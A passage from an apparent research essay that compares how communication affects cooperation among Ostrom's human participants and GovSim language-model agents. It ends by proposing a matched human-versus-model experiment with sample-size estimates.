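Over-usage, by contrast, was about 22 points higher without talk. The flawed denominator may account for some of that difference. The result is also compatible with the efficiency result, because an agent that cuts its catch from 14 tons to 6 lowers its over-usage but may not raise the group's efficiency. GPT-4o's fishery groups were cautious in this way, so they had plenty of room to gain from a better agreement.

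Promise-keeping is harder to compare. People broke 5% of their agreements when they had 10 tokens and 13% when they had 25. Shi and colleagues report mostly much higher rates for language models, but they count every departure from an announcement, while Ostrom counted only investments above an agreed level. GovSim has no published breach rate.

### What else differs between the experiments

The rescaling corrects only for the zero point. The token game and GovSim still differ in almost every other respect that could affect how well talk works.

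| Feature | Ostrom's participants | GovSim's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Face-to-face discussion | Written turns, which reach the next harvest through each agent's notes |
| Timing | Ten silent rounds, then talk before every decision | Talk after every harvest, so none before the first |
| Incentive | Money | An instruction to optimise income |
| Horizon | A resource that resets each round | A stock that carries over and can collapse |
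| Alternative to harvesting | 5 cents a token | None |
| Information | The group's total | Normally each agent's catch, by name |
| Group | Eight different people | Five agents running on the same model |

Among people in a public goods game, a text chat room worked nearly as well as a face-to-face meeting, so the lack of faces and voices in text may not explain the weaker effect in GovSim. What happens to the text afterwards may matter more. An agent may have to find a promise in a set of notes before deciding, which a person who has just promised to invest 4 tokens does not need to do.

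The timing of talk also puts the models at a disadvantage. Ostrom's participants talked before every decision that counted towards their result with talk, whereas the models made their first harvest before talking. If a group emptied its resource at that harvest, as Claude-3 Opus's groups did on the river, its low efficiency still counted in the condition with talk.

Groups of copies of one model may also have less need to talk. Five copies that receive nearly the same prompt will often choose similar amounts without talking, while eight strangers will have different ideas of what is reasonable. Talk adds little if the copies' shared choice is sustainable, and if it isn't, talk may only confirm a mistake they all make. Putting different models in one group would make the comparison with people fairer, but differences in ability would then also affect the result.

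Unlike the human participants, GovSim's agents normally learn who took how much, which should make an agreement easier to enforce. People still achieved large gains from talking, so a lack of information about others' catches is unlikely to explain why talk improved the models' efficiency so little.

The effect of money is harder to judge, because a language model told that a ton is worth a thousand dollars receives nothing it can spend. A model may therefore give up income more readily than a person would. Groups of models that cannot communicate could then show more restraint, which would leave less for communication to improve. But a model may just as well follow the instruction to optimise income more literally than people follow their own interests.

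Talk may still help language models cooperate in other settings. Public messages greatly raised cooperation among the newer models that Seyedin and colleagues tested, although the study's measure of cooperation was loose. In their public goods game, as in the token game, a failed round does not reduce what players can earn in the next.

Talk also helped both people and models in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, which compared them directly. But the people in that study did not naturally use their messages to make commitments, whereas Ostrom's participants quickly agreed on investments and scolded those who exceeded them. The setting may explain the difference, since Ostrom's participants had already played ten disappointing rounds and were then given a discussion period to solve the problem.

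### What a matched experiment would need

The simplest matched experiment would have people and language models play the token game, each with and without talk. The game's payoffs are easy to program, its best outcome is known, and one bad decision by a group doesn't end it. A second experiment could then have people play GovSim's lake scenario, to see whether they also struggle when a breach changes the right quota.

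People and models should use the same text interface. People would type their messages into a chat, and models would receive the full conversation in the prompt for their next decision. This would remove the advantage of meeting in person and the risk that a model no longer has the agreement in its prompt when it decides how much to harvest. All groups should also receive the same information about past investments and the number of rounds remaining.

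People and models also need to follow the same schedule. Ostrom's sequence of ten silent rounds followed by talk is worth keeping if a control group continues in silence, to show how much people and models improve through practice alone. The experimenter could then remove the chat for a few more rounds to test whether agreements last. Some groups of people have continued to do well after losing the chance to talk, and this test would show whether models do too.

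The experiment should use new numbers and a new setting, because a language model's training data may include descriptions of Ostrom's famous experiments, including the advice to limit investment and the finding that communication helps. With a different payoff formula, a model could not simply recall that 36 tokens is best. It might still recognise the type of game, so the experimenter should ask a separate copy of the model to identify the game and predict the result.

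People and models can't have identical incentives, but an experiment could test how much the incentives matter. One set of human groups could play for money and another for points, with the same written instruction to maximise earnings that the models receive. If talk has the same effect with points as with money, payment is unlikely to explain a difference between people and models. Running the game with both 10 and 25 tokens would show whether models respond to a larger temptation as people do.

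The outcome measures should be the share of the maximum net yield and the rate of investments above an agreed level. The same readers should code the human and model conversations without knowing which are which. Hiding the source may be difficult because models write differently from students, so readers could work from short summaries that list only proposals and acceptances.

Testing whether talk affects people more than models means comparing two effects, each of which is itself a difference between conditions, so it takes more data than measuring either effect alone. If group scores have a standard deviation of 25 points within each condition, an 80% chance of detecting a 30-point gap between the two effects would require about 22 groups in each of the four conditions. The human half would need 44 groups of eight, or 352 people, somewhat more than the 288 students whom DeCaro and colleagues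 recruited. The model groups would be cheaper, but 22 runs of one model in each condition would support a conclusion about that model only. Comparing people with language models in general would require the same number of runs from each of several models.
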